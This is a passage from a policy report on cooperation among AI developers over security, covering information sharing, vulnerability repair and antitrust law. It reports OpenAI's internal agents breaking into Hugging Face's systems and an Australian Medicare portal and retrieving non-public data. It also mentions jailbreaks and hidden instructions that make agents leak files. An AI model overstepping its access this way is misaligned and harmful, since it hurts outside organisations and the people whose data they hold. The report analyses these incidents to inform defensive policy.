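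The argument that distillation is dangerous is strongest for cyberattacks. The best models at finding software flaws are general-purpose models with strong coding skills, so copying those skills probably also copies some of the ability to attack. The evidence for other dangers is weaker. Anthropic's statement that copied models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" is a prediction, not a test result. Better evidence would be a test showing that copying gave a model a dangerous ability that its maker could not have achieved otherwise. Some of the danger would remain even if distillation stopped, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights, however its maker trained it.

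People also disagree about which copying is wrong. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic's complaint is based on fraud and breaches of its terms, which are easier to prove than harm to the public.

This sharing seems to serve mainly to protect the companies' business, though it also gives the public some protection against cyberattacks. That mix may make the sharing more durable, because each company loses money when a competitor copies its models cheaply and so is less tempted to free-ride than it is when the threat is biological weapons. However, the Forum could spend most of its effort on the problem that costs its members the most money. Totals for each category of shared information would help show whether it does.

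### Companies outside the Forum

Elon Musk's xAI, which builds the Grok models, does not belong to the Forum. Hugging Face and all Chinese developers are also outside it, as are the banks, hospitals and government agencies that an attacker might target with AI.

A company outside the Forum may have other sources of information. Meserole's testimony cites a May 2026 agreement under which the US government reviews models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Government testers could find a flaw in one company's model and warn another. But they would see only what they tested, while Forum members can pass on attacks they observe among their own customers.

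In February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this, and was also "exploring" what to share with governments. It has not named any outside company that has taken part, or said whether it asked xAI.

Sharing information with Chinese developers is harder. Attackers can misuse models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, so the public would be safer if these developers knew about the latest jailbreaks. But members also exchange information about them as suspected copiers, and a collection of jailbreaks contains working attacks on the members' own models. US export controls may also restrict what members can send to China, and Meserole has asked for clearer guidance on those controls. Members could instead publish a warning after fixing a flaw, as is usual in software. The Forum already publishes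 general security advice but shares specific warnings only with its members.

### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into other organisations' computer systems. The two best-documented cases involved Hugging Face and a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither of the affected organisations was a member of the Forum.

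| Date in 2026 | Event | Who then knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | An agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal | Apparently nobody |
| 4 July | Agents cause an outage inside OpenAI, which fixes a software flaw | OpenAI and the software's maker |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects and stops an intrusion | Hugging Face and, by 16 July, the police |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but nobody knows whose agent it was |
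| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits this publicly | The public |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare break-in | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Nobody at the agency reads the email that day |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | Services Australia |
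| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | Australia's cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | Word reaches the prime minister's office | Also Australia's AI Safety Institute and its cyber security coordinator |
| 24 September | The prime minister discusses the break-in publicly | The public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion in which an autonomous AI agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets. The company reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

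OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day, but only to ask whether it was among the victims. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 19 July, OpenAI found that agents had attacked its own systems. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel login details it had found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

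OpenAI was fairly open after that. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened". By the end of the month, it had brought in outside reviewers, and Hugging Face had published a 23-page report. Security researchers and executives were still pressing OpenAI to share more (Fortune, 2026). According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

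The Medicare case went much worse. OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face incident. An agent researching medical spending had retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, that OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia after recording the break-in, and then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Its email described a "security vulnerability", so the agency's staff began by checking whether the flaw was real.

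Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Earlier that month, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that the agent may also have affected three other Australian government systems.

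### What earlier sharing would have changed

Sharing information through the Forum would probably not have prevented either break-in. The Medicare break-in came first, and OpenAI didn't know about it for almost eight weeks, so it couldn't have shared anything about it during that time.

The outage on 4 July was a better opportunity to share information. It was the kind of near miss that the Forum's brief recommends sharing voluntarily, and it arguably counted as a capability of concern, since the agreement covers cyberattacks and the autonomy of models. OpenAI told the maker of the flawed software, but it is not publicly known whether it told the other Forum members. A warning might have led them to check their own test systems for similar problems. But it would not have reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI failed to stop its agents even though it already had all the information a warning could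 contain. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have done more to protect Hugging Face than any exchange between developers.

OpenAI and Hugging Face took four days to discover that they were looking at the same incident. If Hugging Face had been able to send technical details of the attack to every major developer at once, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner. Hugging Face would then have spent less time wondering about a malicious attacker, although it had already stopped the intrusion.

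Hugging Face's public announcement was the most useful disclosure in the affair. It put the two companies in touch, and the review that followed led OpenAI to discover the Medicare break-in. A private warning among the Forum's members might have been more detailed but would have reached fewer of the people who needed it. Private channels are more useful when the details would help attackers, as with an unfixed flaw.

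The Medicare portal had such a flaw, and earlier notice would clearly have helped. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in and 29 days after recording the incident. During those 29 days, OpenAI knew that outsiders could get into a government website, but the agency that ran it did not. An attacker could have found the same flaw in the meantime.

OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had shared such findings with Hugging Face in July, and on 28 July it wrote that it would continue to notify the owners of other affected services directly. The Medicare delay therefore seems to have resulted from a bad decision or a slow process rather than ignorance of what to do.

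This case is evidence against giving companies long deadlines to complete their analysis. If OpenAI had been required to send a short notice within three days of recording the break-in, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. OpenAI could have sent a fuller account later. This two-stage reporting would also address the Forum's concern about premature conclusions, since nobody would expect the first notice to explain the cause.

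A faster warning from OpenAI would not have been enough. Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice the email, and other parts of the government heard nothing for days. The agency has a 24-hour security centre, but the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A developer needs to know whom to call in an emergency, and the recipient needs to recognise that the message is about a break-in. The Forum can't provide for this because its agreement connects developers only with each other, not with the organisations their models might harm.

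### Plans for an AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing centre for AI security, or AI-ISAC, which might fill part of that gap. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, working with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House's cyber director. Unlike the existing ISACs, the AI-ISAC is meant to spread warnings across many sectors.

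Progress on the AI information-sharing centre has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There is no public sign that the centre has opened since.

Some of the organisations that would work with a new centre doubt that it is necessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres. Banks and power companies already belong to ISACs, and an attack made with AI often resembles any other attack once it reaches them. Meserole likewise told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". Both speak for organisations that a new centre might partly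 displace, but the history of security alliances supports them on one point, since trust takes years to build and is harder to keep in large groups.

The existing channels still don't fully connect AI developers with everyone else. The developer may be the only one who can see that someone is using its model to attack others. The US think tank CNAS (2026) makes this point about an attack carried out largely by AI, which Anthropic detected through internal monitoring. A bank's ISAC would not have had that information unless Anthropic shared it. An AI-ISAC could give developers one place to send such warnings, though existing ISACs could also receive them if they admitted AI developers or agreed to exchange information with the Forum.

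It is also unclear who in the US government would lead. In August 2026, a report urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency (Johnson, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, 2026). But the White House then set up an AI task force without CISA, which experts said could make it harder for the group to work with companies that run critical infrastructure (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, while the 2015 law that protects companies sharing such information was close to expiring (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

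An AI-ISAC might have helped in July if Hugging Face and OpenAI had both been members and Hugging Face had sent it the details of the intrusion. It would have helped less in the Medicare case, because a centre designed for American infrastructure would have no obvious duty to warn an Australian agency, and OpenAI would still have had to decide to report it.

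## Common standards, shared tools and joint repair of software

After a warning, each company still has to fix its own systems, but companies do some of that technical work together by writing guidance, building open tools and repairing software that many of them use. Members' obligations vary a lot. They can ignore the guidance, for instance, while one of the repair projects requires every member to lend it engineers.

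### Guidance on secure AI and on frameworks

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) mainly writes guidance. In its charter, CoSAI (2024) argues that developers face "a patchwork of guidelines and standards" that are often inconsistent. It started with three workstreams, according to MeriTalk. One, on the supply chain, aims to let users trace where an AI system's parts came from, so that a bank downloading a model, for example, could check that nobody had tampered with it. Another helps security teams decide what to invest in as AI changes their work, and the third develops best practices and ways of assessing risk.

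When it started, CoSAI named risks including model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection. Its list did not include the automation of research or help with biological weapons, which are both central to company safety frameworks. A company could therefore follow all of CoSAI's advice and still need its own framework.

According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, anyone can contribute to a workstream, but sponsors get seats on the governing board and the technical steering committee. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024) describes the committee's job as advising the board, overseeing releases and managing the workstreams. The committee's first leaders came from IBM and Anthropic. Board and committee seats give paying sponsors more say than other contributors over what the coalition publishes.

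CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) announced principles for designing secure AI agents and frameworks for defenders. The principles call for agents that stay under human control, work within set limits and leave records that others can check. OpenAI was a founding member, and a year later its agents still broke into Hugging Face's systems. Members don't have to follow the principles, so membership is weak evidence of how a company runs its own agents.

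In November 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on what a safety framework should contain, including ways to identify, test for and reduce risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by then, so the brief mostly put existing practice into common terms. It was probably more useful to companies that hadn't yet written a framework.

Joint guidance becomes part of a company's framework only if the company's own leaders put it there. The clearest example of a common standard in these frameworks is RAND's scale for protecting model weights, which comes from a research institute rather than a joint initiative. Companies can share this standard without making the same commitment. Google DeepMind bases its own security levels on the scale, while Anthropic mostly uses it to advise the industry.

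### Open tools and the dispute over open models

The Open Secure AI Alliance shares resources that defenders can use directly. NVIDIA is contributing open-weight models, data, and research on harnesses, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work. Its contributions include NOOA, a free framework for building agents. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes NOOA as making agents easier to test, trace, audit and govern. If an agent deleted the wrong file, for example, a good trace could show its owner which instruction led to the mistake.

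Few people object to sharing tools like this. Anthropic also shares the harness it built for using Mythos Preview to find flaws, but only with qualifying customers' security teams. Cisco, which belongs to both the Alliance and Project Glasswing, has published a specification that helps other companies build a security evaluation system like its own.

The dispute is about publishing the weights of the most capable models. The Alliance wants governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). NVIDIA says defenders need both open and closed models, so that they can pick the right one for each job and keep control of it where security requires that. It also argues that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions, guardrails and logs, as well as on whether the weights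 are open.

That last point is true only for a defender, who wants those controls to work, because an attacker with a copy of the weights can leave them out. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that if another company released a model as capable as Mythos Preview without strong safeguards, attacks on flawed software would soon cost far less and need far less skill. It conceded that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

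Both companies have a commercial interest in their positions, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Each company's argument also applies best to a different kind of model. If a model finds only flaws that many others can find, it gives attackers little they don't already have, so defenders may as well have an open version. The case for withholding a model is much stronger when it finds serious flaws the others miss, at least until people have had time to fix them. How long that takes is partly an empirical question, and Project Glasswing has produced the best data on it.

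### What Project Glasswing found

Glasswing gave Mythos Preview first to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. After about six weeks, Anthropic reported that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla's figure is the most informative of these because it covers repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

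The organisations that Anthropic invited in June 2026 came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers, as well as companies whose software many others use. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

Anthropic separately used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating.

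### One flaw from discovery to patch

Many devices use wolfSSL, an open-source library, to encrypt their connections and verify what they are connecting to. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so those devices could accept a fake bank site as genuine.

According to *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, Anthropic's public record of the flaw, the company logged and reported it on 26 March 2026, and the maintainer replied the same day. The patch came out 13 days later, on 8 April. Anthropic described the flaw publicly in general terms on 22 May but held back its technical report until 2 June, 55 days after the patch. The convention is to wait about 45 days after a patch before disclosing a flaw, so that users have time to update.

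The wolfSSL library is close to the best case for joint repair, because the company that maintains it does its own security testing and says it fixes reported problems in 36 hours on average. The company was already spending thousands of dollars a month on tests with other AI models, including Anthropic's Opus, but none had found what Mythos Preview did. The findings led to eight public vulnerability records and a new release.

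After the release, manufacturers still have to put the new version of the library into their products, and the products' owners may have to install an update. Anthropic's figures only cover the process up to the patch, so they don't show how many devices are still vulnerable. The Conficker worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, so getting a patch onto devices can matter as much as the earlier steps.

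### Where the repairs get stuck

Most of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found are at a much earlier stage. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of 2 November, covering Mythos Preview and its other models.

| Stage | Number of findings |
| --- | --- |
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
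| Maintainers received a report after outside review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received a report straight from Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Maintainers replied (either route) | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch (either route) | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of everything the models had flagged. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the whole process. The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and many of the flaws they had confirmed were still unreported.

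Faster review would help only if maintainers could keep up. Several have told Anthropic that they are short of capacity, and some have asked it to slow down. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 candidate flaws and 421 patches on the dashboard after an update in late August. Over roughly the next 68 days, the models flagged about 174 more candidates a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need about four years to patch the flaws Anthropic had reported by November.

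That estimate is rough because some of the reports will turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing, some patches appear without any announcement, and many reports were still recent. But the gap is so large that accounting for these factors probably wouldn't close it.

Anthropic has also left some of the checking to maintainers. By May it had sent them 1,129 reports without outside review, which it said it did at their request. By November it had sent 3,225 such reports, 63% of the total, and described requests as only one of the reasons. It acknowledges that these reports may contain false alarms. Skipping outside review gets warnings to maintainers sooner but adds to their work when they were already overloaded.

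Companies can patch their own code much faster. Business customers used Claude Security, an Anthropic product, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed to the companies not having to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The clean-up of the Conficker worm, by comparison, stalled because it depended on strangers.

So far, more money has gone towards finding flaws than fixing them. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits for its model. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and some of their subsidiaries gave $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because credits aren't cash and partners can also use the model to write patches.

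### How far to trust the numbers

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. wolfSSL's experience is evidence against this last claim, though it concerns only one codebase.

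Anthropic's ledger of cryptographic hashes only partly addresses the complaint about trust, because outsiders can't use a hash to check whether a flaw is real or serious until Anthropic publishes the details.

Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers, among the flaws that both had rated. Anthropic's own reviewers had found a similar problem in May. Exaggerated ratings do some harm, because maintainers with more reports than they can handle use severity to decide what to fix first.

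The share of findings that reviewers confirm as real is also less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl. Of five findings from Mythos Preview, Stenberg accepted one as a vulnerability, while another was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates. The model still finds many real flaws, and maintainers can't fix them fast enough, but the number of patches is a better measure of progress than the number of findings.

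### Akrites and the problem of duplicate reports

Maintainers also face pressure from sources other than Anthropic. In January 2026 Stenberg ended curl's rewards for reporting flaws because of a flood of poor AI-written reports. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how better models then produced reports that were mostly worth reading but far too numerous. The team behind OpenSSL, another encryption library, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to about 70. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were using the same tools to find the same bugs.

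A company can't avoid duplicate reports on its own because it doesn't know what the others are about to report. On 25 June 2026, the Linux Foundation and companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI launched Akrites to coordinate reports and repairs (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its shared response team is meant to collect reports, merge duplicates, and give maintainers one confirmed report with a proposed fix. Maintainers keep control of their projects, but if an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites takes over the repairs as a last resort.

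Akrites requires more of its members than most joint initiatives do. Each must lend one to ten engineers and pay a membership fee, according to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. With a little over 20 founding members, that comes to roughly 20 to 200 engineers. Akrites had received thousands of reports by August, and its technology chief, Christopher Robinson, estimated that 30% were duplicates. He expected the Akrites platform, which uses language models to spot duplicates and draft patches, to start taking automated reports in September.

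If Akrites removed all those duplicates, maintainers would have 30% fewer reports to read but just as many flaws to fix. Its engineers may therefore matter more than its platform.

Some developers doubt that the project should keep flaws secret while it works on them. Jonathan Corbet, a long-time Linux developer and journalist, argued that flaws found by language models "are not secret", because others can find them with the same models. On this view, secrecy mainly delays the fix. The duplicates support his argument, since at least two people had found each of those flaws. Garrity also counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

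In the wolfSSL case, by contrast, other models had missed the flaw that Mythos Preview found. Secrecy makes most sense for flaws like this, and becomes less useful as similar models spread. An embargo that was reasonable for Spectre, which few people could have found, may be too long for a bug that any subscriber to a good AI model could find now.

Akrites was one of several new projects for repairing open-source software. Poireault counted five that started within about two months, including Lightwell from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, Athena from the security company Chainguard, and an alliance for the financial sector. Some serve particular customers, as Lightwell serves Red Hat's, so they aren't all substitutes. But if each takes reports and contacts maintainers separately, they could recreate the duplication that Akrites was supposed to end.

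### The US government's clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the US government's own coordination group, a voluntary partnership with AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models but doesn't require it. The order is also explicitly not intended to create a licensing system for AI models.

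The order provided for a clearinghouse, which the government launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Its members are senior officials, including the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Steptoe (2026), another law firm. They are supposed to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws that scans find, and decide which to repair first.

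The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle has already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities. Its announcement doesn't name the participating companies or give the number of flaws received or fixed, so there is less evidence about Gold Eagle's results than about Glasswing's. The government said it would use "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it wasn't planning to pay maintainers much more for repairs.

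A government knows better than companies which systems are most critical to a country, and it can more easily warn water utilities and hospitals that belong to no alliance. However, the NSA also exploits software flaws to gather foreign intelligence, and a list of unpatched flaws would help it do so. Some companies, especially foreign ones, may therefore hesitate to contribute to a list that the NSA can see, much as some phone carriers held back information from a centre inside the government.

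### Who controls access

Coordination determines who hears about a flaw once someone with access to the best models has found it. Under Glasswing, Anthropic decided who got that access. It chose partners by how many people an attack could hurt, which was a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool. But this favoured large organisations, and the small utilities and clinics that Meserole considers most exposed had to wait for their suppliers to fix the software they use.

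Organisations that do get access can't always make good use of it. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had brought the company flaws they had found using frontier models but weren't equipped to fix.

A government can also override a developer's decision. According to Anthropic, the US government used export controls to order the suspension of all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defenders that rely on a closed model can therefore lose it because of a decision by the developer or by a government, and foreign defenders have particular reason to worry about government decisions. This supports NVIDIA's argument for models that defenders can run themselves, though once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it from defenders or attackers.

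Restricting access gives maintainers a limited time to repair flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the reported open-source flaws. This is a reason to be wary of publishing the weights of such a model soon, and an even better reason to spend more on repairs, since unpatched flaws will still be there when somebody else builds one.

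### Letters with and without obligations

Companies can also act together by signing a statement, which requires very little of them. On 24 July 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting open-weight AI models. Axios reports that Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed by the following Monday.

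Signing the letter did not oblige Google or OpenAI to publish the weights of any model. Most of the five questions don't apply to a letter like this, because its signatories promised nothing and no event would require them to act. The letter may still influence legislators who are considering limits on open models, which was probably its purpose.

A month earlier, the founders of Akrites had published an open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* (2026). Its language is just as general, but its signatories, including Anthropic, were also joining an organisation that charges fees and borrows their engineers.

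## What competition law lets rival AI companies agree on

An AI developer can decide on its own to delay a model, add tests or turn away a customer for safety reasons, but agreeing with rivals to do the same may break competition law (called antitrust law in the US). A company that holds back a model alone risks losing customers to a faster rival. An agreement to hold back together removes that risk, which makes it attractive to people who worry about safety. Competition authorities distrust such agreements because the risk of losing customers pushes companies to improve their products.

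### The rules in the US and the EU

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade somehow, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made an agreement, which needn't be written or secret. Companies that independently do the same thing at the same time haven't made an agreement.

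Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Price-fixing is the usual example, and agreements to restrict output can fall into the same class. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefit.

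Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses, and any one defendant may have to pay the whole sum. Suppose an unlawful agreement cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months. The loss would be $60 million and the award $180 million, and a company that sold only a quarter of the subscriptions could owe all of it. A cautious company lawyer may therefore block cooperation that is probably legal.

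In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint AI slowdown would largely fit that description. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions, and if it doesn't, the European Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

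In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing it. The three had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, and they agreed not to compete on it. An AI case could turn out differently, because AI developers would say they were holding back a danger rather than a public benefit. But the carmakers were fined for an agreement about technical development alone, without any price fixing.

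### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered an ethics rule that barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and build dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence. It held that judges applying the rule of reason ask how an agreement affects competition, and that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition is harmful. An industry that needs an exception for safety has to get one from Congress.

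The case for slowing AI together looks a lot like the engineers' argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The second claim would reassure a company's investors, but a plaintiff could quote it as a description of what competitors gain by restraining each other.

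A better argument for developers is that joint testing makes models more reliable, which gives customers a better product. Courts can count that as a benefit to competition. The argument is strong for testing whether agents leak their users' email, but much weaker for testing biological weapons risks, because most victims of those weapons would not be customers.

Competitors can also break antitrust law by capturing the body that writes safety standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic tubes that protect electrical wiring wanted its product approved in a private association's fire-safety code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel tubes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury put the plastic company's losses at $3.8 million, before tripling.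 The Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel-tube maker the protection that antitrust law gives to lobbying government, because the association was a private body whose members had money at stake.

The Court did not object to safety standards based on expert judgment, as long as the procedure for setting them prevents bias. Three leading AI developers could write a good test, but if open-weight models failed it for reasons unrelated to danger, the companies that make those models would have a plausible claim.

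### The protections that already exist

Companies were once nervous about sharing even basic facts about hackers. In 2014 the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tried to reassure them with a joint statement that antitrust law does not, and should not, prevent companies from properly sharing cyber-threat information. This information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. But the statement left customers, competitors and states free to sue.

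Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other against a cyber threat. The Act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

The 2015 act has become an unreliable protection because it keeps expiring. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, Congress revived it that November, and it has since depended on short extensions. It was close to expiring again in mid-November 2026 and still applies in December only if it was extended further, so companies can't assume that it does. Sharing that took place while the act was in force stays protected, and most sharing of this kind would be lawful without it, so a lapse mainly leaves companies less certain of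 their legal position.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* asserts that the act doesn't cover the new risks from AI. That is too sweeping, because some of them fit its definitions:

- **Jailbreaks and hijacked agents.** The act covers ways of defeating "security controls", meaning measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. Hidden instructions that make an agent leak its user's files fit easily. A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a toxin fits poorly, since the attacker hasn't damaged the system or stolen its data.
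- **Distillation.** Using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a model might count as an attack on confidentiality. But the act excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service, so the answer could depend on how the copier got access.
- **Dangerous capabilities.** A model's ability to help design a pathogen is a fact about the developer's own product, and the act doesn't cover it. If the model finds a flaw in someone's software, the act does cover the flaw.

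A 2004 law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, limits the antitrust liability of bodies that write voluntary standards. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the antitrust agencies within 90 days of starting pays only actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests, work by consensus and allow appeals. A group of three developers would probably not meet these requirements. The law also protects only the organisation, so a member such as Google or OpenAI could still owe triple damages for what it did as a member.

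Companies can ask the enforcers in advance whether a plan is lawful, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months. In late 2024, the enforcers withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have issued none on AI security.

### A bill to exempt AI security work

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced a bill to fill these gaps (tracked in AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill lists six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation by China and other "covered nations", help with biological or cyber weapons, and AI that escapes human control.

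The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would allow companies to exchange information and assistance about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A House version, filed as an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026), would also require notice to the FTC.

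The companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the action serving other ends. That test would be hard to meet for work against distillation, because such work protects the companies' revenue as well as the public. Developers would also need internal controls on how they used what they learned. Even if they met these conditions, the government could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

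The conditions on an agreed delay are looser in other ways. The companies must notify the Justice Department but don't need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. The notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why a model was late. The 2015 act forbids exchanging customer lists and plans for future competition, but the bill omits both prohibitions. Companies could hardly agree on a delay without discussing their release plans, but the omission also applies to ordinary information sharing.

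Just Security calls abuse "highly unlikely" under these safeguards, but its authors are not neutral, since their institute advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. Google also supports the bill, but its statement in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) mentions sharing threat intelligence and developing standards and benchmarks, not agreed delays.

### From sharing an address to shutting out a rival

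| What the companies do | Under US antitrust law | 2015 act, when in force | The bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
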